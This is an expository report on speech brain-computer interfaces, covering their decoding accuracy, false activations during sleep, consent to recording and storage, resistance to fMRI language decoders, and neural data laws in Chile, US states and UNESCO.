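The two results are closer than they look, because one counts sentences and the other counts words. His home sentences averaged 10.7 words. If each word had an independent 99% chance of being right, 0.99^10.7, or about 90%, of sentences would be perfect. At home he came to prefer silent mouthing, for which his test accuracy was 96.5%. That would give about 68% perfect sentences. The actual figure, 53.3%, corresponds to about 94% of words. (This is rough, because sentence lengths vary and errors bunch together.)

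Part of the remaining gap comes from the system itself. A bug in the decoder's background calibration lowered accuracy until the researchers fixed it on day 412, and the most accurate decoder was not available until around day 600. Card and colleagues also found that accuracy varied with fatigue, speaking rate, sentence length and topic. T15 often ran several sentences together, which made an error-free result less likely, although the decoder once correctly decoded 215 words in a row.

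The ratings also set a rough upper limit on false activations while he was awake. He rated about 7.7% of the sentences (14,100) as incorrect. If the decoder had produced all of these when he was not trying to speak, it would have made about four false activations per hour of non-speaking time.

The true rate is probably much lower. In the supplement, T15 told Card and colleagues that he calls a sentence incorrect when fewer than two-thirds of its words are right. He thought most of the completely wrong sentences were very short ones, where he was trying to get one exact word and the decoder had little context. Those would be real attempts that the decoder got wrong. But the upper limit could exclude outputs he never rated, including those that appeared while he was asleep.

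### Text from a sleeping user

The submitted manuscript included a figure comparing T15's brain signals during "sentences" from when he was alert and when he was tired or asleep. A reviewer asked whether the decoder had really produced sentences while he slept. Card and colleagues confirmed that it had "sporadically" detected speech and decoded nonsense.

They classified him as tired or asleep if the eye tracker had recorded no gaze for at least two minutes. By this measure, he was alert for 139,364 sentences and tired or asleep for 3,714 (2.6% of the total).

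Some of the 3,714 may be sentences he meant to say. He could have been drowsy but talking, or awake and out of the eye tracker's range. He told the researchers that he turns off sentence rating three or four times a week, sometimes because he is moving his chair too far from the tracker or needs to talk quickly in an emergency. He guessed that this affects less than 1% of his sentences. One percent would be about 1,800, so such sentences could make up a substantial part of the 3,714.

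The method also misses false detections that happened while the participant was looking at the screen. Gaze data can show that he was awake, but not that he was trying to speak. If the decoder picked up a silent thought while he was reading an email, the analysis would count the resulting sentence as one produced while he was alert.

The text of the article, its supplement and the review file give no rate of false detections per idle hour, awake or asleep. The rate during sleep depends heavily on the missing number of hours. The sentences with eye-tracking data make up about 78% of his total, which suggests that they cover roughly 2,970 hours of use. If all 3,714 outputs were false, the rate would be:

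| Share of running time spent tired or asleep (assumed) | Hours | False outputs per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 149 | 25 |
| 10% | 297 | 13 |
| 20% | 594 | 6 |

Even the lowest rate in the table is far above that of the Utrecht woman's night mode, which made about one false call per 100 hours. But her false calls woke a caregiver, while a nonsense sentence on T15's monitor stays silent unless someone chooses to play it.

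The outputs were also spread unevenly across days. On 37% of days, at least five sentences fell in the tired or asleep category. Even if all the remaining days had four, the days with five or more must have averaged at least 16, so an overall average would understate the number on a bad day.

T15's brain signals may help reduce these errors. In a separate session, the researchers recorded him while he was awake, trying to sleep, sleepy and asleep. The average power of the signals from his electrodes differed significantly between these states. A developer could use this difference, or the missing gaze data, to pause speech detection automatically.

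Missing gaze alone would be a poor trigger, because it would also silence him when he was away from the eye tracker. Combining the two signals would probably be safer, but researchers would still need to test how often this stopped him from speaking when he wanted to.

### Controls that arrived during home use

T15's system gained several of its safeguards after he had started using it without researchers present:

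| Days after surgery | Change |
|---|---|
| 281 | Home use without researchers begins |
| 358 | He can control his own computer with the neural cursor |
| 462 | Privacy mode |
| 484 | Option to turn off speech detection |
| 561 | An animation shows when the decoder detects speech |
| 563 | A care partner can operate the BCI's screen with an ordinary mouse |
| 565 | Cursor control pauses while he looks at the BCI's screen |

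T15 used the system at home for about 200 days before he had an option to turn off speech detection. The animation moves as soon as the decoder detects speech, so it may help him notice when the decoder has reacted even though he wasn't trying to say anything. The cursor pause prevents stray clicks on his computer while he is looking at the other screen.

Privacy mode, which T15 can turn on or off at any time, puts a red border around the screen. It raises questions about consent and also leaves a gap in the evidence, because researchers can't count false activations in periods the software didn't record. Those periods may well include some of the conversations in which an unintended sentence would matter most.

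From day 361, the software gave recent sentences to the language model as context for the next one and displayed them to help visitors follow the conversation. A nonsense sentence from a false activation could in principle influence the wording of the next real sentence, though the researchers don't report whether this happened.

### What he asked for

Peracha and colleagues developed the interface with T15 over 22 months. They held two short check-ins a week, exchanged messages between sessions and gave him formal surveys every six months.

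Much of the work went into giving the participant a way to correct errors. In the first design, he had to repeat a whole sentence if one word was wrong, which proved impractical. The researchers then built three versions of a correction screen. The first offered complete alternative sentences, and the second added alternatives for single words on a separate screen. The third put both on one screen and let him add, delete or type words.

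| Version of the correction screen | Average time per correction | Sentences fully correct afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Whole sentences | 19 s | 40% |
| Sentences and words on separate screens | 34 s | 41% |
| Sentences and words on one screen | 62 s | 59% |

The newest version took more than three times as long as the first, but he still found it worthwhile. He used word-level correction for 91.2% of the sentences he fixed successfully. It took an average of 46 seconds per sentence, long enough to say more than 40 new words. At these average times, correcting his 23,566 sentences would have taken about 280 hours, roughly half as long as he spent speaking.

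Correcting a sentence therefore takes much more work than confirming one. Peracha and colleagues note that full accuracy matters in a report but often not in conversation, where "mostly correct" may be enough. At T15's request, the researchers also added a "one word wrong" rating, which lets him tell the other person that a sentence is nearly right without fixing it.

He didn't correct every sentence. He said that if one was complete garbage, he marked it incorrect and moved on. The correction records therefore provide little evidence about false activations, since stray output would usually be nonsense too.

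The design process also produced a horn button. Like the night mode in Utrecht, it lets the user get someone's attention without relying on the system to decode a sentence correctly.

Harrell said the three improvements he would most like are a portable system, a wireless one, and a decoder that turns brain activity directly into a voice in real time. Real-time speech would help him keep up with his daughter and her friends, whose noise he says he loves, but it would also remove the pause in which he can now read a sentence before anyone hears it. A child's noisy visit would be a good test of such a decoder, because he would be listening to several voices and wanting to interrupt them.

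### Company trials in late 2026

Neuralink has released the most striking results, mostly through announcements and demonstrations. *让渐冻症患者开口的马斯克，还不是第一名* (江流川, 2026) reports that the company announced on 28 October that a person with ALS had reached 75 words a minute within a week of implantation. The word error rate was 5.8% with a 125,000-word vocabulary.

By the end of October, Neuralink had not published a full paper that would let outsiders assess these results. It was unclear whether 75 words a minute was an average or a peak, and whether the user was reading prepared sentences. Those details would only clarify how well the system decodes intended speech. Finding out what it does when the user is silent would require a separate test.

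The training method makes such a test more important. *neuralink shows brain implant turning thought into spoken words for als patient* (Particle News) reports that engineers trained a decoder on sentences that a participant first spoke aloud, then mouthed and finally only imagined. The decoder therefore learns to turn inner speech into words, which is the opposite of imagery-silenced training. The system still made errors and had a delay of a few seconds, and the company was working towards real-time voice output. *ALS Patient Speaks Again After Neuralink Turns His Thoughts Into Spoken Words* (Quintet, 2026) describes a third VOICE participant who also communicates by thinking words.

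Neuralink has also demonstrated activation by an imagined keyword. 凤凰网's *马斯克脑机接口最狠升级！Grok接入大脑，意念可操控AI了* (2026) reports that when a participant with ALS imagines saying "Hey Neuralink" followed by a task, an agent based on the AI model Grok starts and carries out the task on his computer. In the demonstration, it opened YouTube.

A false activation could have larger effects in a decoder that controls an agent than in a speech decoder. One decoded sentence can start the agent on a whole sequence of actions, whereas someone using a cursor watches every step and may need dozens of clicks to finish a task. If the decoder misclassified a passing thought as a request to send an email, the agent might send it before the user noticed. Requiring confirmation before any action that is hard to undo would reduce this risk.

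"Hey Neuralink" may also be easier to trigger by accident than T12's phrase, "chitty chitty bang bang", because it has 10 phonemes rather than 14. In the earlier example, where each phoneme doubled the evidence, this would reduce the likelihood ratio from about 16,000 to about 1,000. A participant in a Neuralink trial presumably also hears, reads and thinks the company's name quite often.

According to 凤凰网, engineers built eight new features, including keyword activation, during a 72-hour stay at the participant's home. To show with 95% confidence that the keyword triggers by mistake less than once a day, they would need about three days of recordings with no false triggers, which is as long as the entire visit. They may have tested the feature before or after the stay, but a successful demonstration isn't enough to establish that rate.

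Another new feature sends the decoded speech into a phone call as audio. The participant used it to call his wife for the first time in seven years. The other person on a call hears an unintended sentence as soon as the system speaks it, and can't see the user's face to judge whether he meant it.

Paradromics reported its first real-time speech results on 14 September 2026. The participant, a woman in her 60s with a motor neuron disease that has severely affected her speech, received the company's fully implanted device in June. She answered open-ended questions and talked to her grandchildren by phone. The company says the system decoded her first free sentence, "Okay, I have a lot to say", without errors.

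The company also found distinct patterns of brain activity for attempted and imagined speech. Its chief scientific officer, Vikash Gilja, said the team can also see structure associated with listening and with preparing to speak. A decoder would need these differences to respond only to attempted speech. But patterns can be distinct on average and still overlap often enough to cause errors, as happened in the surface-grid studies. It would be useful to know how often the decoder spoke while she was listening to her grandchildren.

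Matt Angle, chief executive of Paradromics, expects that BCI users will soon control AI models more effectively. If he is right, a small decoding error in Paradromics' system could cause a large action, as it can with Neuralink's agent.

The published click test of Synchron's Stentrode, a mesh electrode that sits in a vein, was described earlier and had only 100 seconds of rest in each run, which is too short to estimate how often the device clicks by mistake over a day. 江流川 argues that developers in China need to build up public, reproducible data and a way of evaluating BCIs in Chinese. Evaluation in another language should include false activations from the start, since a threshold that works for English phonemes may not suit Mandarin sounds.

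### What one highly motivated user can show

T15's results show that a person can use a speech BCI at home for years, without researchers in the room, and find it worthwhile. They also show that reviewing and correcting text is practical for someone who types, talks and works with the system all day. A short laboratory study could not have tested years of independent use or all-day correction.

More hours with T15 would make the estimate of his own error rate more precise, but they would be much less useful for predicting how often the next user's decoder would misfire, because they wouldn't show how much error rates differ between people. Those differences can be large. Among the five epilepsy patients who listened to syllables, one person's brain activity triggered the classifier 3 times in 70 and another's 65 times.

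T15 can also still move his mouth and make sounds. In Scientific American's *Brain-to-Speech Tech Good Enough for Everyday Use Debuts*, the neurosurgeon Edward Chang warned that a user's remaining function "may be very important" and that the results may not extend to people with more severe paralysis. Someone with weaker signals might need a lower detection threshold, which would let through more unintended output. T15 has also kept good eye control throughout the study, and he relies on it to rate, correct and play sentences.

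He is unusual in other ways. He had spent his career in climate advocacy and investigated the research team carefully before joining, and he calls himself a "super user". His wife connects the equipment each morning, and engineers adapted the software to his requests. Knowing that his ratings would improve the decoder gave him a reason to keep making them. A person with less support or less interest in the research might stop rating sentences, or turn the system off, after a few nonsense ones.

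Harrell writes that losing the ability to sing to his daughter "really gutted" him, and that he can't imagine his life without the BCI. Someone who can still communicate fairly well by other means would have less reason to put up with unintended output, so his tolerance of errors is weak evidence of what other people would accept.

The next home study could measure false activations by letting users rate an output as "I wasn't trying to speak", which would separate stray output from badly decoded attempts. This would be a small software change, and the researchers have already added one rating at T15's request. To calculate how often false activations occur, the software would also need to log how long speech detection was on and how much of that time the user spent speaking. It could do this without saving any words, so counting could continue in privacy mode if the user agreed. Outputs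 during sleep would need a separate check because a sleeping user can't rate them.

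## Consent to recording, decoding and storage

Participant T15 gave written consent to join the BrainGate2 trial in 2023. The researchers added a privacy mode 462 days after his surgery, so the consent form he signed at enrolment is very unlikely to have explained how it would work. He now chooses which sentences to play aloud and can decide at any time whether the system keeps a record.

BCI users consent in two ways. Enrolment consent is an agreement, usually written, to surgery, recording and research. Users express moment-to-moment consent through their actions each time they start, pause or hold back output. Neither form can replace the other, and both become hard to interpret in someone who is losing the ability to communicate.

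### What a signature can't cover

Consent is informed when people understand what will happen and are free to refuse it. Informed consent works reasonably well for an operation, because a surgeon can describe the risks in advance, but badly for the 183,060 sentences decoded for participant T15, because nobody knew in 2023 which of them would be about his health or his colleagues.

An activation signal doesn't establish that a user consents to storage. Suppose he attempts to tell a friend, "Don't tell my sister I've stopped the treatment." The attempt is good evidence that he wants the friend to hear the sentence, but it doesn't show that he wants the software to store it, or that he remembers it will. An imagined keyword has the same limit.

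Some recording also happens when the user can't give a signal. Recordings made while the Utrecht participant slept, for example, helped researchers design her night mode. Those recordings depended entirely on what she had agreed to earlier.

### Five separate permissions

A user could reasonably accept some parts of the process and refuse others:

| Permission | How T15 can refuse | What he loses by refusing |
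|---|---|---|
| Recording | Ask a care partner to disconnect the cables | All use of the BCI |
| Decoding | Turn off speech detection | Speech through the BCI until he turns it on again |
| Release | Leave a sentence unplayed and unsent | The chance to say that sentence aloud |
| Storage | Turn on privacy mode | Any saved record of that period |
| Reuse for training | Turn on privacy mode | Improvements to the decoder from that period |

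Release is the easiest to refuse because he can refuse it for individual sentences and keep using everything else. Recording is the hardest to refuse because doing so takes away his voice and requires another person's help.

Privacy mode prevents both storage and reuse of a session's data. Card and colleagues saved the data from all sessions outside privacy mode and used them to train later decoders. A user might prefer a middle option, such as keeping a transcript of a medical appointment without adding it to the training data. Before privacy mode was added, T15 presumably had to stop using the BCI if he wanted a conversation to go unrecorded.

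The user's accuracy ratings also affect how his data is reused, because later decoders train on the sentences he marks as correct. During live use, the software has a 67% chance of adding each new sentence to the training set and otherwise keeps it to check the decoder's progress. He marked about 98,000 sentences as fully correct, so the training data may include tens of thousands of things he said to family, colleagues and clinicians.

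T15 knew that his ratings also determined which sentences could be used for training. But because one button served both purposes, he couldn't confirm that a sentence was accurate without also allowing training on it. If he wanted to keep an accurate sentence out of training after saying it, he might be tempted to mark it as incorrect, which would protect his privacy but make the accuracy records wrong.

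Withdrawing permission is harder than refusing it in advance, because deleting a recording doesn't remove its influence from a network already trained on it. But the newer of T15's two speech networks takes only 24 to 36 hours to train on a single graphics card, so researchers could delete a sentence and train a replacement network without it. That would be much harder for a company whose decoder was trained on recordings from thousands of users.

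Storage also concerns the people who talk to T15, because his sentences may name them and his motor cortex responds to speech he hears. Nobody has shown that home recordings reveal what visitors say in open conversation, but a visitor might reasonably want to know that the system is recording.

### Withheld text and public recordings

T15 gave separate written consent for photographs and videos, and Card and colleagues published a few of his home sentences with his permission. They don't share the rest of the transcripts or the neural data from his home use, because that would compromise his privacy.

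Kunz and colleagues withheld the text decoded while T15 and T16 were thinking freely. This text was a harder case because both participants had agreed to take part in the study, but neither had composed the output or chosen to say it. Publishing it would have exposed a private thought if the text was accurate, or credited them with a thought they never had if it was wrong.

Withholding text gives limited protection if the recordings behind it are public. The neural data needed to reproduce this study are public, so other scientists can use them to check the work. But researchers can't recall a public dataset, and future decoders may extract more from it than current ones can.

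Researchers already run decoders on stored recordings, as the Utrecht team did with its night data. Someone who agrees to indefinite storage is therefore also agreeing to analysis by software that doesn't exist yet. A consent form could set a deletion date or require researchers to ask again before they use a new kind of decoder.

### Asking someone who can barely answer

The Utrecht participant communicated with an eye-gaze device and by blinking when she enrolled. *Implanted brain-computer interface functionality during nighttime in late-stage amyotrophic lateral sclerosis* reports that she consented through a procedure designed for people with severe communication impairments.

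A consent procedure has to establish both that the person understands the proposal and that they agree to it. Someone who can only blink can't explain the risks in their own words, but can answer yes-or-no questions about them. A researcher might ask whether the operation could cause an infection, whether it will cure the disease, and whether the person can leave the study later. If the correct answers are a mixture of yes and no, someone guessing would get ten questions all right about once in 1,000 attempts.

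Consent is also easier to renew while the person can still communicate clearly. The Utrecht study had natural occasions for this, such as the 2020 operation to replace the participant's transmitter and the later changes to her night mode.

Her caregivers stopped logging calls because they couldn't tell which ones she intended, but the night mode stayed on at her request for about six months after that. The communication problems that made her calls uncertain would also have made her answers about the night mode less certain.

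There was a good case for leaving the decoder on. The user had told the researchers several times that she was satisfied with it, and turning it off would have removed her way of calling for help at night. The main drawback was that false calls would wake her and a caregiver. The case would be weaker for a speech decoder that might send private sentences to other people.

Advance instructions would help in both cases. While users can still answer reliably, they could decide what should happen if their answers become inconsistent. They might want to keep a call button for as long as possible but stop speech decoding and storage much earlier. They could also name someone to make decisions the instructions don't cover.

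Withdrawing from a study doesn't necessarily mean removing the implant, which would require another operation. During the 2020 surgery, doctors disconnected one of the woman's electrode strips from the transmitter, capped its lead and left it in place. An advance instruction should therefore specify whether the person wants the hardware removed, disconnected or switched off.

### Consenting through the device under test

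Asking a person through the BCI whether they want to keep using it is risky, because a decoding error could reverse the answer. Suppose that a participant has been happy with the study, and the researchers think there is a 90% chance she wants to continue. They ask, and the decoder outputs "no". Bayes' rule gives the probability that she really wants to stop:

| "No" answers in a row | Decoder is right 90% of the time | Decoder is right 75% of the time |
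|---|---|---|
| One | 50% | 25% |
| Two | 90% | 50% |
| Three | 98.8% | 75% |

After one "no" from the better decoder, the participant is as likely to want to continue as to refuse. Even after three "no" answers from the worse decoder, there is a one in four chance that she wants to continue. Researchers who hope to keep a participant could easily dismiss a real refusal as noise.

(The figures assume that each answer is equally likely to be wrong and that errors are independent. A decoder that tends to output "yes" whenever the signal is weak would break both assumptions.)

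Asking the question both ways can expose that kind of bias. If she answers "yes" to both "Do you want to continue?" and "Do you want to stop?", the channel isn't working. Questions with known answers, such as whether her name is Anna, provide another check. Any reliable signal outside the BCI, even a slow one, is better still.

Researchers also have to decide how to interpret a lack of response. A decoder failure will look like refusal if the participant must click to continue, and like consent if she must click to stop. Pausing after an unclear answer is usually safer for data collection, which the researchers can resume later, but it may be wrong for the function she uses to call for help.

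Even with a perfect decoder, people would feel pressure to agree if the trial's device were their only practical way to talk, because they would lose it by leaving the trial. They are freer to refuse storage or reuse if refusing doesn't affect their access to the device, as with privacy mode. Leaving the research shouldn't affect their access either, although it would be hard to keep an experimental implant working without a research team.

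### What participants did to resist a brain scanner

The examples so far involved people who chose to have a BCI. The best-known experiment on resisting a language decoder used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood flow and oxygen levels in the brain without surgery.

Tang, LeBel and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic reconstruction of continuous language from non-invasive brain recordings*, tried to recover the meaning of a story from the brain activity of someone listening to it. Their decoder worked in three steps:

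1. Participants listened to many hours of stories in the scanner, and the researchers trained a model to predict each person's brain response to a given text.
2. For a new recording, a language model proposed possible next words.
3. The software predicted the brain response to each proposal and kept the ones that best matched the recording.

For example, if the candidates were "she opened the door" and "she bought a horse", the software would keep the one whose predicted response was closer to the measured response. The output was therefore a paraphrase at best. The study's supplement also includes text decoded from imagined stories and from films.

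The researchers then asked participants to resist. While a story played, participants silently named and imagined animals or told themselves a different story. Doctrow's *Brain decoder turns a person's brain activity into words* reports that the decoder could no longer reproduce the story they were hearing. Medical Xpress (2023) describes the resistance as easy and complete. Science News Explores' *Neuroscientists use brain scans to decode people’s thoughts* adds that doing maths problems also worked, though Doctrow lists only the first two methods.

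This is good evidence that people can stop this kind of decoder from picking up a story they are hearing, but weaker evidence that they can keep their thoughts private. The three main participants knew exactly when the test was happening and had to resist only for short periods. One of them, Alexander Huth, was a senior researcher on the project.

The method may also reveal whatever the person thinks about instead. If they silently tell a different story, the decoder may decode that one, as it sometimes could with imagined stories. Revealing a list of animals does no harm, but the person has to choose the substitute carefully and keep thinking about it.

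### Training on other people

Tang and colleagues also reported that a decoder trained on one person produced unintelligible output for another. This seemed to protect people better than resisting the decoder, since anyone could avoid decoding by refusing to spend the hours in a scanner that training required.

Tang and Huth (2024) weakened that protection in *Semantic decoding across participants and stimulus modalities*. They trained decoders on reference participants and transferred them to a new person by matching the brains' responses to stories and films. They published the full study in 2025. *Rapid cortical mapping with cross-participant encoding models* notes that silent films are enough for the matching, so the new person doesn't have to hear or understand any language.

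Using films to train a language decoder has a medical purpose. People who have lost the ability to understand speech can't train a decoder by listening to stories, but they may be able to do so by watching a film. Using films also makes it harder for people to recognise what they are cooperating with. Someone who agrees to watch a cartoon in a scanner might not expect the recording to help decode language from their brain.

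Transfer also gives people a reason to care how researchers reuse other people's recordings. Reference participants might consent to share their data because it reveals little about them, but it could make it easier to decode someone who never agreed to train a decoder.

The new person still has to lie in the scanner and pay attention, and having a lot of data from that person is still valuable. *Optimizing fMRI Data Acquisition for Decoding Natural Speech with Limited Participants* (2025) found that collecting more data from each person improved decoding more than adding people did. The study had only eight participants, with 13.5 hours of data each, and the result might change with much larger groups.

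Decoders are also hard to train on private thought, because researchers have no record of what a person thinks or when. When someone listens to a story in a scanner, researchers know every word and when it occurred, so they can train a decoder without asking the listener anything. *The current status of foundation models in decoding inner speech* describes continuous decoding of inner speech without implants as an open problem, partly because no visible behaviour marks when inner speech begins.

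### Typing in a magnetic scanner

Brain2Qwerty, a more recent AI decoder from Meta, recovers the exact wording of typed sentences without surgery, but it requires a lot of cooperation. *Scientists at Meta decode typed sentences from brain activity* (Dolan, 2026) describes the published study. The decoder works best with magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields through a large helmet.

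The 35 volunteers were healthy, skilled touch typists in Spain. They read a sentence of five to eight words, waited 1.5 seconds and typed it from memory on a keyboard without magnetic parts. They couldn't see or correct what they typed. To keep their eyes still, they looked at a small square that turned slightly with each keystroke.

The decoder used half a second of brain activity around each keystroke, and a language model then corrected the letters. On average, it got 29% of characters wrong.

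*Brain-to-Text Decoding* (Lévy, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, shows that the system mostly detects finger movements. Its wrong letters tended to be close to the right ones on the keyboard. Training required the identity and exact time of every keystroke, so an eavesdropper who could train the decoder would already have the text typed during training. Lévy and colleagues note that this training method can't work for people who are completely locked in, because they can't type.

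Meta released a second version in June 2026:

| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| People in the MEG analysis | 19 | 9 |
| Recording time per person | About 1 hour | 10 hours |
| Average result | 29% of characters wrong | 61% of words right |
| Best participant | 18% of characters wrong | 78% of words right |

Meta's *From Brain Waves to Words* (2026) says the new version can decode sentences in real time and works directly from raw brain signals, without a separate step to detect neural events. This removes some of the technical barriers to decoding someone against their will. The most important barrier remains, because the volunteers were actively typing throughout, and a person who didn't want to be decoded could stop typing.

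Meta found that decoding accuracy kept improving as the data grew, which gives developers a reason to collect more recordings and keep them. Its research partner is releasing the dataset from the first version, so recordings from volunteers who spent about an hour in the scanner may be reused for years.

### How large the risk is

Researchers disagree more about how soon mental privacy will be at risk than about what current decoders can do. Huth thought "Oh my god" when he saw that the fMRI decoder worked on his own recordings, according to Scientific American's *Advances in Mind-Decoding Technologies Raise Hopes (and Worries)*. In the same article, the neuroscientist Rafael Yuste calls the loss of mental privacy "a fight we have to fight today".

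Huth was more reassuring in November 2025, when he discussed his decoder and a newer one by Tomoyasu Horikawa. According to Scientific American's *AI Decodes Visual Brain Activity*, the newer system writes descriptions of what a person is seeing or picturing. Both researchers told Kozlov that their methods don't go too far, because they require participants' consent and can't discern private thoughts. "Nobody has shown you can do that, yet," Huth said.

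Neural decoders cannot recover private thoughts as complete, intelligible sentences. Kunz and colleagues found traces of uninstructed inner speech with implants, but they could not decode free thinking accurately. These methods technically require a person's cooperation, but that does not establish consent. A prisoner or an employee might cooperate under pressure, and a volunteer might cooperate with one study without knowing that someone will reuse the recording in another.

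Jerry Tang, who led the fMRI study, told Medical Xpress that policies to protect people should be introduced while the technology is still at an early stage. That seems sensible even if the present risk is small, since the transfer result weakened one of the original study's two main protections only about a year later.

Rainer Goebel, a neuroscientist at Maastricht University, told the Science Media Centre that implants are in principle better at decoding speech than methods that work from outside the head. The Gallant Lab (2026), a brain-decoding research group, expects people to use invasive methods only in rare medical situations, which would limit how many people are exposed to the risks of such decoding. *Ethical considerations for the use of brain–computer interfaces for cognitive enhancement* (Gordon and Seth, 2024) considers a future in which healthy people also choose implants,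 and lists privacy and autonomy among the main concerns.

Kunz and colleagues report that potential users and researchers are concerned that a speech BCI could read users' internal monologue. Yet all three participants who tried the inner speech decoder preferred it to attempted speech. They may have trusted the researchers, or thought that easier communication was worth some loss of privacy.

A decoder's need for the user's cooperation does little to protect people who already have implants. T15 has supplied thousands of hours of recordings, and his decoder adapts to him every day. He also can't keep silently naming animals to disrupt decoding whenever the system is on. His privacy depends much more on who can obtain his recordings and who can change the software that decodes them.

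## Neurorights proposals and neural data laws

Neural data laws mainly cover recordings, not the software that decodes them. They control when a company may collect, keep, share or sell measurements of the nervous system. Most exempt clinical trials, which include nearly all current speech BCI users. None of the binding neural data laws discussed here requires an activation signal or an off switch, or limits false activations.

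Medical-device regulators have more influence over how a decoder behaves, because they can keep it off the market. But US guidance on implanted BCIs doesn't list any test of what the decoder does when the user isn't trying to communicate.

### The rights proposed in 2017

Two papers from 2017 shaped most of the later debate. In *Towards new human rights in the age of neuroscience and neurotechnology*, Marcello Ienca and Roberto Andorno proposed four rights:

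- **Cognitive liberty:** the freedom to decide whether to use neurotechnology on oneself, including the freedom to refuse it.
- **Mental privacy:** protection against other people collecting, storing, using or sharing information from a person's brain without consent.
- **Mental integrity:** protection against unauthorised and harmful interference with a person's neural activity.
- **Psychological continuity:** protection of a person's identity against changes that others make without consent.

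Mental privacy is the proposed neuroright most relevant to a speech decoder that picks up inner speech. Ienca and Andorno wanted it to cover brain information that people don't consciously control, which a false activation may reveal.

The right to mental integrity is a poor fit for a decoder that speaks a private thought aloud. Under the proposed definition, a violation requires direct manipulation of neural signals, a lack of informed consent, and physical or psychological harm. Such a decoder may well cause harm, but it reads neural signals without manipulating them.

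Of the proposed neurorights, cognitive liberty comes closest to supporting an off switch that users control themselves. It includes the freedom to refuse neurotechnology, and that freedom is weaker for someone who has an implant and needs another person to disconnect it.

The second paper, *Four ethical priorities for neurotechnologies and AI*, by Rafael Yuste, Sara Goering and colleagues, begins with an imaginary trial participant who controls a robotic arm through a BCI. One day, after he gets annoyed with the research team, the robotic hand crushes a cup and hurts an assistant. He apologises for what he calls a malfunction, but wonders whether his annoyance played a part. This would be a false activation that even the user couldn't explain.

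Yuste and colleagues' priorities were privacy and consent, agency and identity, augmentation, and bias. On privacy, they recommended that people have to opt in before anyone shares their neural data, and that governments strictly regulate its sale. They illustrated the concern about agency with a brain-controlled robotic arm that crushes a cup. They mainly wanted international treaties to protect agency, and didn't propose a test or an error limit for the arm.

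### Chile's constitution and the Emotiv case

Chile amended its constitution in October 2021 to require that scientific and technological development respect life and people's physical and psychological integrity. The amendment also requires legislators to regulate how technology is used on people, with special protection for brain activity and the information that comes from it.

The amendment has no exemption for implants or medical research, and "information that comes from" brain activity plausibly includes decoded sentences. But the amendment leaves the detailed rules to legislation, so a developer can't tell from its text whether a decoder needs an off switch.

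The best-known case concerns a consumer headset that Guido Girardi, a physician and former senator who had championed the amendment, bought from the US company Emotiv. The headset records brain activity through the scalp. According to The Transmitter's *Govern neurodata by how it’s used, not where it’s from* (2026), Girardi chose the free licence, which gave him no access to his own recordings. The recordings stayed in Emotiv's cloud even if a user deleted their account. The privacy policy he had accepted also let Emotiv share the data for purposes he had never specifically approved.

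Chile's Supreme Court ruled in Girardi's favour in August 2023 and ordered Emotiv to delete his data. It also said that the authorities should review this kind of technology before companies sell it in Chile. José Muñoz, who wrote the Transmitter article and contributed to a brief supporting Girardi, says this was the first court to find that a consumer neurotechnology company had violated someone's constitutional rights by failing to protect their brain data.

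The ruling supports treating storage and reuse as separate permissions, since accepting general terms wasn't enough. It offers much less guidance on decoding, because Girardi complained about what the company kept and shared. Chileans can enforce the right themselves by bringing a constitutional claim, but usually only after something has gone wrong.

### Four US state laws

Alston & Bird's *Unlocking the MIND Act* names four states that had passed neural data laws by September 2025: California, Colorado, Connecticut and Montana. All four laws are now in force. Their wording is similar, but small differences in the definitions matter a good deal for BCIs.

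Colorado protects neural data as a type of "biological data", which the statute limits to data that someone uses, or intends to use, for identification. A speech decoder uses T15's brain signals to work out what he is saying rather than to identify him. Read literally, the law may not cover speech decoding, even though it is one of the most revealing uses of a BCI.

California's law has no such limit. It covers information that comes from measuring activity in the central or peripheral nervous system, unless a company inferred it from non-neural information. A sentence decoded from cortical activity probably qualifies, although the definition doesn't mention decoded text.

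California's protection is also weaker because a business generally doesn't need consumers' permission before using their sensitive information. Consumers can tell the business to limit that use, but only if it uses the information to infer characteristics about them. A company could argue that turning attempted speech into text doesn't do this.

Connecticut and Colorado require consent before a company processes sensitive data, including neural data. Connecticut's definition of neural data covers only the central nervous system, so it includes data from an implant in the cortex but excludes data from a wristband that reads nerve signals in the arm.

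Montana added neural data to its genetic privacy law and requires consent for several separate uses. The law excludes the physical effects of neural activity, such as pupil dilation and movement, so it probably would not cover the eye-tracking records that Card and colleagues used to judge whether participant T15 was awake.

Colorado's law generally applies only to companies that handle the personal data of at least 100,000 residents a year, or 25,000 if they also profit from selling personal data. A company could implant devices in every eligible patient in the state and still fall below these thresholds. Connecticut removed its minimum for companies that process sensitive data, which makes its law much more relevant to implants.

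Even so, none of these laws would give T15 much protection at present. He is in a trial run by a public university in California, and the California law applies to businesses. It also exempts clinical research that follows recognised rules for protecting participants. The exemption makes some sense, because ethics boards already oversee trials. It becomes a problem if a company starts selling the device and a user assumes that the trial's protections still apply.

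State attorneys general enforce all four laws. District attorneys can also enforce Colorado's law, and a dedicated privacy agency can enforce California's. Users generally can't sue over a violation themselves, unlike Girardi in Chile.

Workers may be less free than patients to refuse brain sensors if they could lose their jobs for refusing. Johnson (2026) reports in *Would you trust your boss with data about your brain?* that companies, lawmakers and unions in California are competing to shape how data from these sensors can be used.

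### The federal bill

The United States has no comprehensive federal privacy law. Antonopoulos explains in *Neural data as the newest frontier in data privacy* that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can pursue companies whose handling of neural data is unfair or deceptive. But the FTC works case by case and can't directly regulate medical devices, which are the Food and Drug Administration's responsibility.

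The FTC could probably act against a company that promised not to store inner speech and then stored it. Its case would be weaker against a company that kept its promises but sold a decoder that often spoke by mistake.

Three Democratic senators introduced the Management of Individuals' Neural Data Act, or MIND Act, in September 2025. Cooley's *The MIND Act* (2025) notes that the bill would apply to implanted BCIs as well as wearable devices. According to Inside Privacy, the bill would require the FTC to study how existing law governs neural data and where more regulation is needed. The White House science office would also issue guidance on federal agencies' use of certain neurotechnology.

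The *Management of Individuals' Neural Data Act of 2025* would produce a study, not a standard for decoders. The study could still be useful if the FTC looked at decoded output as well as data sales. The congressional record shows that the bill was referred to the Senate commerce committee. It will expire when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless it becomes law first.

### International recommendations

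UNESCO's member states adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology in November 2025. Inside Privacy's *UNESCO Adopts First Global Framework on Neurotechnology Ethics* describes it as a rights-based framework that covers devices from design to disposal. This scope is useful for implants because consent problems continue long after surgery and may also arise when a company stops supporting a device.

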